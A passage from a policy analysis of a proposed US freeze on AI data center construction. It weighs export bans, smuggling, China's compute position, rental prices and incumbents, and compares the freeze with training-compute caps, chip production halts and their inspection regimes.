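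Smuggling is the other weakness. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI compute. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Manufacturers can also be deceived. Huawei used a front company to obtain millions of chip components from TSMC, according to the House Select Committee on China's *AI chipmaker end user restrictions undermined by loopholes*.

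A nearly worldwide ban would create many more customers for smugglers, but it would also take away their usual method, which is to buy chips in a country where they are legal and send them on to China. Smugglers would have to claim that the chips were for something other than AI, such as weather forecasting, and a large order of Nvidia's best chips for that purpose would look suspicious.

The Commerce Department already restricts AI chip exports to some of the countries where data centers would most likely be built instead. In November 2026 it issued a rule requiring licenses for exports to five more countries (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). They are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The rule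 is meant to keep Chinese customers from using data centers there remotely. An American company moving its own work to Johor, Malaysia, might well get a license, so this rule alone would not prevent much construction from moving abroad.

### Outcomes with and without the ban

Suppose a strict freeze prevents 30 gigawatts of American AI data centers by the end of 2030, a little over half of the 54 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds. Without an export ban, companies might add 12 gigawatts abroad. They would have to build most of that in 2029 and 2030, roughly doubling the rate of construction outside North America. More than 12 gigawatts seems unlikely so soon, but if the freeze lasted longer, the share of prevented capacity built abroad instead would keep rising as other countries built power plants and grid connections.

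If people often evaded the ban, the extra capacity might be 3 gigawatts. If the government enforced it strictly, foreign capacity would fall, because the ban would also stop sites that other countries had planned before the freeze. At Knight Frank's rate, the world outside North America would add about 24 gigawatts in four years. If a quarter of that were AI sites that could no longer get chips, the ban would prevent another 6 gigawatts, and the leakage rate would be negative.

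| Export ban | Change in foreign AI capacity | Leakage rate | Net reduction worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +12 GW | 40 percent | 18 GW |
| Often evaded | +3 GW | 10 percent | 27 GW |
| Strictly enforced | −6 GW | −20 percent | 36 GW |

These inputs are guesses, but the export ban could plausibly double the freeze's effect on the world's AI capacity. People who want a moratorium to slow AI should therefore care almost as much about the ban as about the freeze.

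The export ban is one of the easiest parts of the bill to drop. Supporters who mainly want lower electricity bills do not need it, and chip makers and allied governments would lobby against it. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, predicts this kind of compromise in *'Pausing AI' is bad policy and worse politics*: "You'll get a pause, but perhaps not the export ban." Leicht thinks a pause without the ban would be worse for safety than no pause.

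### China's position

The United States has far more AI compute than China. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship another 23 million in 2026. If 72 percent of those 43 million go to the United States, it will have about 31 million. China had roughly 2 million at the end of 2025, and Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, should produce the equivalent of 880,000 more in 2026, less than 4 percent of the number Nvidia is expected to ship.

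Under a freeze, though, Nvidia's output would matter much less, because American companies could not install the chips. China would be catching up with a fixed target. If China relied on Huawei and Huawei's output stayed at its 2026 level, catching up would take more than 30 years. If output doubled every year, China would overtake the United States in early 2031, a little over four years after a freeze that began in January 2027. (This ignores chips that wear out and chips from other makers.)

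Doubling every year is conceivable, since the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip from sitting idle. It has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's projected output through 2028. Its chips are also likely to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

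What would happen after that is less clear. Chinese memory production is growing, and Huawei plans to release its first AI chip with stacked layers of circuitry in 2030, which would partly make up for its less advanced factories. A three-year freeze with an export ban would probably leave the United States well ahead in compute, but a ten-year freeze might not. Purser also points out that long-lasting export controls encourage China to develop its own chips, and a permanent ban would give other countries a reason to buy them.

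In the short run, the ban would be harder on China than current policy is. In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to export certain advanced chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The Sanders bill would end those sales, at least for use in AI. Chinese companies also use American chips by renting data centers abroad, which Epoch AI described in April 2026 as generally legal. They could keep renting existing data centers, but the ban would stop new ones from opening with American chips.

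A freeze without the ban would be much better for China. American chips would go to data centers in places like Johor, where Tencent and Alibaba already operate, and Nvidia, having lost most of its growth at home, would press for permission to sell more to China. The objection that a moratorium helps China is therefore strong against a freeze alone, but much weaker against the Sanders bill in its first few years.

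### What the United States would lose with the sites

Even if leakage were low, the United States would lose some influence over the data centers that moved abroad. An inspector from the Department of Energy can enter a data center in Texas but not one in Abu Dhabi, and an American court can't easily order a foreign power company to cut off a data center's electricity. The host government could demand access to the computers or seize them. It might also be unclear whom to regulate. Epoch AI, for example, does not know who owns the chips at the DayOne site in Johor, which have as much computing power as 584,000 H100s.

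Leicht argues that compute, capital and talent would regroup "outside of democratic jurisdiction," and that the industry would have learned to avoid governments likely to pause it. Even one country that refused to cooperate could become a haven for AI development. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want democracies to host most of the world's AI data centers, because they expect authoritarian governments to hide failures and use AI for repression. They think democracies should build a larger share, but they do not think the world needs to build faster overall.

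Supporters of a freeze can reasonably reply that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft would still be American companies, with most of their executives, researchers and customers in the United States. Congress could regulate how they used foreign data centers, much as it already punishes American companies for paying bribes abroad. Operators typically replace chips and servers every three to six years, so a foreign site would keep needing hardware that the United States could withhold. Sites in Canada or Finland would also still be in democracies.

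This reply is strongest for American companies and over the next several years. It is weaker for a foreign company that hired away American researchers and bought existing chips, and it would fail once China or another country could supply good chips in large numbers. The ban would also use up much of the United States' leverage, because a government already cut off from American chips would have little more to lose by refusing to cooperate.

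## Whether a freeze would protect companies that already have compute

A freeze would probably benefit companies that own finished AI data centers, at least for the first few years, because they could charge more for computing power while competitors could not build more. It would be worse for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute and are counting on data centers that have not been built yet, and worst for newcomers. But many owners would lose half-built campuses, and the Sanders bill would stop them from installing newer chips.

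### What scarcity would do to rental prices

AI companies can rent chips by the hour. When there are too few chips to meet demand, their owners can raise prices until some customers drop out. The owners then earn extra income, which economists call a scarcity rent, without having built anything. High prices normally lead someone to build more data centers. A freeze would prevent that, so prices would stay high for as long as demand did.

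In mid-October 2026, an Nvidia H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Suppose customers rent a million H100s at $2.74 and a year later would want 1.5 million at that price. Without a freeze, cloud companies install another 500,000 chips and the price stays the same. With a freeze, customers have to compete for the original million. If they spend as much in total as they would have on 1.5 million, the price rises by half, to $4.11.

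If a chip costs its owner $1 an hour to run, the owner's hourly margin rises 79 percent, from $1.74 to $3.11. Over a year of constant use, the owner earns an extra $12,000 per chip, or $12 billion for all one million chips.

The size of the increase depends on how easily customers can do without the compute:

new price = old price × (growth in demand)^(1/ε)

Here ε (the elasticity of demand) is roughly the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises 1 percent. With demand growing 1.5-fold:

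| Elasticity (ε) | Price per chip-hour after a year | Extra income per chip per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (customers cut back easily) | $3.36 | $5,400 |
| 1 | $4.11 | $12,000 |
| 0.5 (customers cut back reluctantly) | $6.17 | $30,000 |

These numbers are invented, apart from the starting price. But rental prices have been rising even without a freeze. They were up about 30 percent for the year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. In October, Nebius, a specialist cloud company, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent (Scott, 2026). Old chips usually get cheaper to rent. Yet in November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said customers were renewing long leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Prices rose while companies were building very quickly, so a halt to building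 could push them up a good deal further.

### Owners, renters and newcomers

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the total, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta had about a tenth. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

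According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Elon Musk's xAI was the only large independent AI developer that owned most of its compute. It is now part of SpaceX, which rents some of that compute to Anthropic.

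| Group | Examples | Position when a freeze begins |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX | have working sites, and often unfinished ones |
| AI companies that rent | OpenAI, Anthropic | have contracts, many of them for capacity that is not yet built |
| Newcomers | start-ups, cloud companies without a finished site | have to rent at the market price or wait |

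The ownership figures count chips, but under a freeze the scarce item would be a finished building with a power supply. A company with new GPUs and nowhere legal to install them would have little computing capacity to rent out. Some of the gains would therefore go to the owners of the buildings, who at some sites include developers and outside investors. Anthropic reportedly planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, but this would protect it from a freeze only if it also had somewhere to install them.

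A freeze would be hardest on newcomers. Many of the largest projects on BloombergNEF's list belong to companies that have never built a data center, and most of them would have no data center to operate. A start-up that wanted to train a frontier model would have to outbid existing customers for chips. It could still build products on other companies' models, but those companies would be paying more for compute and would probably raise their prices.

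### OpenAI and Anthropic against their landlords

Long contracts would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from some of the price increases. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. Anthropic itself reports about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

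But a contract does little good if a freeze stops the landlord from finishing the building. According to Parekh (2026), Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and planned to have 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. If it reached 5 gigawatts on schedule and a strict freeze began in January 2027, it would have only a third of the capacity it planned for 2028. A freeze in 2029 would affect it much less, because most of those sites might be open by then.

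It is unclear who would bear the cost of the missing capacity. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either include a termination right or depend on conditions such as the supplier obtaining financing, facilities or regulatory approvals (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*). AIStockWire marks another $441.7 billion as non-cancelable, including minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic could end those deals if the supplier committed a serious breach and did not fix it. But contracts often excuse a supplier when a new law makes delivery illegal, so a freeze might not count as a breach.

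Anthropic's accounts show that having to rent compute at short notice can be expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, the company used $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which it said cost "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and it went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million. It attributed this change mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

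SpaceX would be in an especially strong position. Its two agreements with Anthropic are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. During a freeze, SpaceX could find another customer, take back the chips to train its own models, or demand a higher price from Anthropic, which would have few other places to get compute.

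Other landlords would have reasons to be more careful. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, so each would lose money if its tenant failed. All of the roughly $300 billion of Oracle contracts in AIStockWire's count are with OpenAI. That would normally give OpenAI a lot of bargaining power, but it would have less during a freeze, because Oracle could easily rent its finished sites to someone else.

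The AI companies might also be able to pass higher data center rents on to their customers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, to $17.0 billion, which suggests strong demand for its models. If only a few companies can make the best models, they could raise prices and keep part of the extra profit created by the shortage of data centers. Their share would depend on whether good models or data centers with power were harder to replace.

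Google looks best placed for a freeze. It owns more compute than anyone else, designs its own chips and has a leading AI lab, Google DeepMind. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. As cloud contracts expired, Google could raise its prices or give the chips to DeepMind, and either choice could hurt a competitor.

### What happened with taxis, hospitals and power plants

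Governments have often restricted new assets while sparing existing ones, a practice known as grandfathering. New York City's taxis are a clear example of its effect on prices. The city froze the number of cabs in 1937 and issued hardly any new licenses, called medallions, until the 1990s. By 2014, a medallion could sell for more than $1 million. Many drivers did not own one and paid an owner for each shift, roughly as Anthropic pays other companies for computing capacity.

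Taxi medallions lost more than 80 percent of their value after Uber and Lyft put thousands of cars on the road without them. Under a freeze without an export ban, data centers abroad could similarly reduce the value of existing American ones, as could algorithms that needed far less compute. The comparison is weaker in that AI chips become outdated within a few years, while a medallion was as useful after 50 years as on the first day.

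Hospital regulation provides better data. Many states have certificate-of-need laws, which require a hospital to prove that an area needs more beds or equipment before adding them. In *Does Removing Certificate-of-Need Regulations Lead to a Surge in Health Care Spending?* (1998), Conover and Sloan found that long-standing laws were associated with about 2 percent fewer beds, higher costs per day and per admission, and higher hospital profits. A construction freeze should have larger effects, because states approve many hospital applications, while a freeze would allow no new construction. Demand for AI is also growing much faster than demand for hospital beds.

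The Clean Air Act of 1970 is the best comparison for the ban on upgrades. It set strict standards for new power plants but largely exempted old ones unless their owners substantially modified them. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found in *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993) that utilities kept old plants running longer as a result, though they could not show that this raised emissions. The government later began suing owners who modified old plants without meeting the new standards. According to Bushnell and Wolfram's *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012), owners at risk of a lawsuit then appear to have invested less in their plants.

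Data center owners might react the same way if they were unsure which repairs counted as upgrades. But a utility could still build a new plant if it paid for pollution controls, and this possible competition limited how much an old plant could earn. Under a freeze, companies could not build new AI data centers at any price.

### Reasons to think that incumbents would lose

The ban on upgrades would do limited harm to owners, because their American competitors could not upgrade either. An old chip can still rent for a high price if no domestic competitor can install a better one. Owners would mainly fall behind companies abroad, but the export ban would keep most of those companies from getting new American chips.

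Chip failures could be a bigger problem, because the bill might not let owners replace a failed chip with a newer model. A long freeze could therefore reduce the number of working chips. The price of computing power would rise further, but an owner who lost many chips could still earn less.

The largest loss would come from unfinished projects. In the example above, each chip's hourly margin rises from $1.74 to $3.11 under a freeze. Suppose one owner has 500,000 chips running and was about to open a site with 500,000 more. Before the cost of buying chips, the owner would earn about $15.2 billion a year from a million chips without a freeze, and about $13.6 billion from half as many with one. It would also have spent money on an empty building, although it might recover something by selling the new chips.

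By the same calculation, an owner gains from a freeze if it was planning to add less than about 79 percent to its stock of chips, and loses if it was planning to add more. The average owner in the example was planning to add 50 percent, so it gains. A freeze would therefore tend to help companies that already had a lot of compute and were growing slowly. It would hurt the fastest builders, including some of the largest companies in the industry.

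Specialist cloud companies could suffer most, because many borrow heavily to build sites for a few customers. One of them, Lambda, has a commitment from Anthropic, $34.9 billion of which ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. Musk, whose company competes with these firms, wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing businesses that depended on AI data centers. If a freeze bankrupted some specialist companies, larger ones could buy their working sites and own an even greater share of computing capacity.

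Share prices are weak evidence of what investors expect a freeze would do. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, according to Scott (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Threats Cloud Energy Plays*, even though moratoria had been a major issue in the midterms. An economist had called local opposition to data centers the biggest threat to the company (Tiarsmith, 2026, *As Anthropic's IPO Looms, The Company Faces A Significant Risk*). Investors may have thought a national freeze was unlikely. If a freeze would reduce a company's value by 20 percent, but investors put its probability at 2 percent, the threat should lower the share price by only 0.4 percent, which is too little to detect amid ordinary daily price changes.

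Lobbying is better evidence of whether data center owners expect to profit from a freeze. If they did, some would probably support one or keep quiet, but the industry's main trade group opposes it. Hospital associations, by contrast, have often defended certificate-of-need laws, which require state approval for new health facilities. The data center industry seems to expect to lose more from stalled growth than it would gain from higher rents. It may also fear the regulations that Congress would have to pass before building could resume.

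Companies that opposed a freeze could come to support it once it was in place. After a few years they would have written off their unfinished campuses, while their working sites would still be earning high rents. Some might then lobby quietly against letting competitors build again.

### Ways to share or reduce the gains

The Sanders bill would require a law sharing AI companies' wealth before the freeze could end, but it would do nothing about their extra profits during the freeze. Congress could address those profits in several ways.

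Congress could require owners to rent some of their compute to competitors, universities or start-ups at a regulated price. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 similarly required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals, and the companies fought over the terms in court for years. An access rule would help newcomers, but someone would have to decide who qualified. It would also not slow AI development, and might spread dangerous capabilities to more developers.

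A windfall tax would be simpler. If Congress took half of any rent above $2.74 an hour, owners in the example would pay about $6,000 per chip each year, or $6 billion in total. The tax would hardly discourage new capacity, since the freeze would already forbid it. The main difficulty is that companies don't always charge rent for the chips they use themselves, as when Google's chips are used by DeepMind. Tax officials would have to estimate what those chips would have earned on the open market. Otherwise, companies that kept compute for their own models would avoid the tax.

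Instead of a complete freeze, Congress could auction a limited number of construction permits. The public would then receive much of the value that scarcity adds to new sites. Existing owners would still keep their gains on old sites, however, and the richest companies would probably buy most of the permits. It would help to cap the number of permits each company could hold, as federal regulators once capped holdings of mobile phone spectrum. Auctions would please people who want slower growth more than those who want no new data centers at all.

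### Fewer developers and AI safety

If a freeze left fewer companies able to train frontier models, that would have advantages for anyone worried about losing control of AI. The government would have fewer companies to inspect. Three or four developers could agree on safety standards more easily than twenty, and each might feel less pressure to release a model before testing it properly.

But the remaining companies would have more power over everyone else. They could decide which businesses and researchers got access to the best models and at what price. Independent safety researchers, who often have little money, might be unable to rent enough chips to check the companies' claims. A government that relied on three companies for military and scientific work might also hesitate to punish one of them.

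A lead in compute could become harder to overcome as AI does more of the research. Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." A company that reached that point could use its chips to run AI researchers as well as serve customers. Competitors without chips could not then catch up by hiring clever people, as start-ups have often done.

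Compute may become very concentrated even without a freeze. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 percent to about 80 percent within five years if they keep growing a third faster than everyone else. A freeze might prevent that, because both companies depend on new construction. The companies that rent compute to them, especially Google, would then gain influence, but the number of leading developers would fall only if OpenAI or Anthropic could no longer afford to compete.

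The government could get some of the oversight benefits of a freeze without imposing one. Five companies already own 71 percent of the chips, so Congress could require them to report which customers use very large amounts of compute. These reports would make frontier developers easier to find without making it harder for new ones to start.

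## How a construction freeze compares with a cap on training compute

A construction freeze limits where companies can install chips, while a training-compute cap limits what they can do with the chips they have. Under a cap, companies could keep building data centers and serving customers, but could not use more than a set number of operations to train a model anywhere. A cap would restrict frontier development much more directly than a freeze. It would also be harder to enforce, because officials would need to know how companies were using their chips.

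### Thresholds, registries and penalties

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety group where Peter Barnett works, have drafted a treaty that would impose a cap worldwide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with two thresholds:

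| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| more than 1 septillion (10^24) | prohibited |
| 10 sextillion (10^22) to 1 septillion | allowed with the coalition's approval and monitoring |
| less than 10 sextillion | allowed without approval |

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations as the upper threshold allows, and even DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could download in 2025, took four or five times as many. The treaty would therefore stop frontier training, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep increasing what a given number of operations can achieve.

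A government could choose a looser cap. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" and note that regulatory proposals often use 10 septillion operations as the threshold for closer scrutiny. They prefer counting operations to testing models for dangerous abilities, because officials can apply a limit before training and tests may miss dangers that nobody anticipated. But they would use tests to update the limit, and officials would lower it if a new model performed as well as an older one after much less training.

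To enforce a cap, a government would need a registry of chips. Under the MIRI draft, countries would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored data center. At 30 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take 24 days to reach the lower threshold and more than six years to reach the upper one.

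The registry would have to be nearly complete. If officials missed 1 percent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, they would miss 200,000 H100 equivalents. If one developer could link those chips together, it could match Grok 4's training run in about 100 days. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had already brought more than three times that number into China, though presumably to many different buyers.

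Al Ramiah and colleagues would also make chip sellers check their customers' identities, as banks do, and record each change of ownership. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes that chip owners report their computation to a national agency and an international one. Later, the hardware would send the figures directly to the international agency, so officials would not have to rely on the owners' word.

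Penalties would depend on who broke the rules. For companies, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention fines and the seizure of illegal chips. They compare their system to income tax because some rules would prevent violations, as withholding tax from wages does, and audits would catch the rest. For countries, the MIRI draft begins with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could take stronger action to disrupt the offender's AI development. In *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett says this might require military force in extreme cases.

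### What inspectors would have to see

Breaking a construction freeze takes months, and satellites can photograph the cranes. Breaking a cap can take less than a day. For a site with 100,000 H100s at 30 percent utilization, the time needed to reach the MIRI draft's upper threshold is

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.3) ≈ 33,000 seconds,

or about nine hours. An inspector who visited once a month could easily miss a violation. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips, at least at first.

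The inspectors would have to tell training from inference. Large training runs usually need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a finished model can answer questions on a few. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to distinguish because the model spends much of its training producing answers, which looks like inference. Inspectors would also check that developers with approved runs used only permitted methods. They would have to know how much training a model had already received, or a company could split one large run into many small ones.

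Some of the tools needed to enforce a cap on training compute already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technology for tracking chip shipments and for inspecting and continuously monitoring data centers as highly ready. It gives a low rating to chips that report their own location or limit their own use, which means that no working prototypes exist. The Compute Pause Button would depend heavily on such chips. Some would count their operations and stop at a limit, while others would need a new license to keep running. Millions of chips already in use lack these features, so an early cap would have to rely mostly on people inside the data centers.

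That much inspection may be manageable, because fewer than 100 sites hold almost half of the world's AI compute. Barnett suggests keeping inspectors at AI companies permanently, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. He also cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear weapons sites despite deep distrust. If two countries could not agree on how to monitor working chips, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but their citizens would lose the AI services those chips provided.

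### Why a cap would also need limits on research

Better algorithms would weaken a cap even if every company obeyed it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Someone running 16 unmonitored H100s for a year at 30 percent utilization could train a model as capable as Grok 4 after a little over seven years of algorithmic progress at the slower rate, or two years at the faster rate.

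Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but officials would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and perhaps eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Barnett thinks any attempt to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research.

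Restricting algorithm research is the most troubling part of the proposal. Governments already restrict some nuclear research, but computer scientists can develop an algorithm with a laptop and a few rented chips, so inspectors might have to read their private work to detect violations. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would also face a serious First Amendment challenge. Capping each researcher's compute would be less intrusive, but Barnett's earlier study suggests that it would not slow algorithmic progress much.

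A construction freeze has the same weakness, and the Sanders bill does nothing to address it.

### A halt to chip production

Governments could also stop factories from making new AI chips, which Barnett and colleagues call a chip production moratorium. Only dozens of highly advanced factories worldwide make these chips, and they are large, expensive and easily damaged. Rival countries could confirm that a factory had shut down from satellite images and its electricity use, without sending anyone inside a data center. Barnett and colleagues write that one country might impose the halt alone as a last resort. It would presumably do this by cutting off the equipment and materials the factories need.

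Advanced chip factories also make processors for phones and laptops. Shutting a factory completely would be easy to verify but would cause shortages of ordinary electronics. If the factory stayed open for those products, inspectors would have to check which designs it was making, and Barnett and colleagues give this kind of inspection only a medium rating for readiness.

The halt would also not restrict existing chips, so its effect depends heavily on when it starts. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis wrote in 2025 that companies might not yet have built the hardware needed for dangerous AI, and that a halt might delay such AI by decades even without controls on existing chips or research. That now seems very optimistic, because companies already have millions of chips and could keep enlarging their training runs for some time by moving chips from other work to training.

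### The three restrictions side by side

The table compares the freeze in the Sanders bill, the cap on training compute in the MIRI draft, and a worldwide halt to chip production. Better algorithms would weaken all three measures, though the MIRI draft has provisions meant to restrict such algorithms.

| Test | Construction freeze | Training-compute cap | Chip production halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | new AI data centers and upgrades | operations used to train a model | the supply of new AI chips |
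| How officials detect violations | satellite images and site visits | a chip registry and constant monitoring | satellite images, power use and factory inspections |
| Ordinary cloud services | can mostly keep growing | can keep growing | may run short of new processors |
| AI inference | can grow very little | can keep growing | can grow until unused chips run out |
| Main ways around it | moving chips to training, building abroad | hidden chips, linking small clusters | existing chips and stockpiles |
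| International reach | US sites, plus a ban on hardware exports | every country in the coalition | every country that makes the chips |
| Tightening | Congress would have to close existing sites | officials lower the threshold | governments would have to remove existing chips |
| Lifting | takes years to have its full effect | takes effect at once | factories need time to restart |

A cap would disrupt ordinary users much less than a freeze. A hospital could buy more AI services every year, although it might have to use the same models for a long time. Data center owners would also have less reason to seek compensation, because they could finish their buildings and rent them out for inference. A cap would most hurt companies that depend on releasing better models.

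Congress could impose a cap on training compute without a treaty and apply it to American companies wherever they trained their models. OpenAI might avoid a construction freeze by moving a training run to Malaysia, but the cap would still apply there. A domestic cap would not bind a Chinese company, however. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also argued that a US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

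A cap would be easier to adjust because it is a number. Aguirre proposes letting the international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change compute thresholds without a full vote of the European Parliament. Congress could give an American agency similar authority, as long as the law granted it explicitly.

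A well-enforced cap on training compute would be better than a construction freeze at preventing companies from training more powerful models. It would do little to reduce turbine pollution or electricity demand, because companies could keep building data centers for inference. The choice is less obvious for someone who wants to slow AI but doubts that governments can monitor chips. A freeze would slow AI less than a well-enforced cap, but officials could detect most violations with methods they already use.

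### Hardware overhang

If companies gain computing capacity during a restriction but cannot use it for training, AI capability can jump suddenly when the restriction ends. This is known as a hardware overhang. The size of the jump depends on how many chips are ready, whether they have power, and how much algorithms have improved.

Suppose a company has computing power equal to 2 million H100s and has just finished a training run about the size of Grok 4's, using 10 percent of its chips for 100 days. Congress then imposes the MIRI draft's cap for three years. The company can still sell inference, so it keeps buying chips and doubles its computing power every year, reaching the equivalent of 16 million H100s. When Congress repeals the cap, the company uses 40 percent of its chips for one training run. That is equal to 6.4 million H100s, 32 times as many as the earlier run used.

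If researchers also made algorithms three times as efficient each year, the new run would have 864 times the effective compute of the old one (32 × 3 × 3 × 3). Without the cap, companies would have taken about 2.7 years to get that far at the normal growth rate of 12-fold a year. With it, a company would get there after three years plus a 100-day training run, so the cap would delay frontier models by only about seven months. If the cap came with an effective ban on algorithmic research, the gain would be 32-fold and the delay would be nearly two years.

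Suppose that Congress instead imposes a strict construction freeze for three years. The company can keep training, so it doubles the size of its largest run by using 20 percent of its chips. It can't install more chips during the freeze, but it orders newer ones and stores them. When the freeze ends, it uses them to replace the chips in its existing buildings. AI chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so the same power supply can run the equivalent of about 5.5 million H100s. If the company uses 40 percent of that capacity for one run, the run has 5.5 times the computing power of its largest run during the freeze.

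That would normally be about eight months of progress. If replacing the chips took six months, the company would need a little over nine months to finish the run, so it would not progress much faster than usual.

| | Cap, research allowed | Cap, research banned | Strict freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents running on the last day | 16 million | 16 million | 2 million |
| H100 equivalents in the first large run afterward | 6.4 million | 6.4 million | 2.2 million |
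| Increase in effective compute over the best earlier model | 864-fold | 32-fold | 5.5-fold, plus any new gains in algorithms |
| Normal time for that increase | 2.7 years | 1.4 years | 8 months |
| Time needed after the restriction ends | about 3 months | about 3 months | about 9 months |

These cases are invented, and the first two probably exaggerate the jump. A company that had not trained a large model for three years would have to relearn how to do it, and would want to test a run 32 times larger than any before. How many chips it would add is also uncertain, because it might attract fewer customers if it could not release better models.

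The freeze could cause a second, later overhang. While it lasted, companies could reserve land, order transformers and arrange power for dozens of campuses, and utilities could probably build power plants and transmission lines. The campuses could then all open about two years after the freeze ended, instead of over several years. Stockpiling would be easier under a freeze with a fixed end date, because a company could time its chip deliveries. Under the Sanders bill, nobody would know the end date in advance, and chips bought too early would become outdated in storage.

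A halt to chip production would leave the smallest hardware overhang, because companies would have few new chips to install when the halt ended and factories would need time to resume full production. Companies could still benefit from any improvements in algorithms.

A government could avoid most of the overhang from a cap by raising the limit gradually. The example training run on 6.4 million H100s would use about 16,000 septillion operations. If the limit started at 1 septillion and officials raised it tenfold every six months, the company would have to wait two and a half years to do that run. A freeze would be harder to end gradually, because Congress could limit the number of permits but cannot control how quickly every approved site opens.

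But a cap can end gradually only if the government stays in control of the process. A new president might stop enforcing it, or the treaty might collapse after one country accused another of cheating. Scher and colleagues warn that a country could also break the agreement and quickly train a dangerous model on chips it already had. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the chip factories. Their proposal leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI, and they hope that strong monitoring and enforcement would prevent cheating.

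### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders has also proposed a more direct restriction on AI development. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

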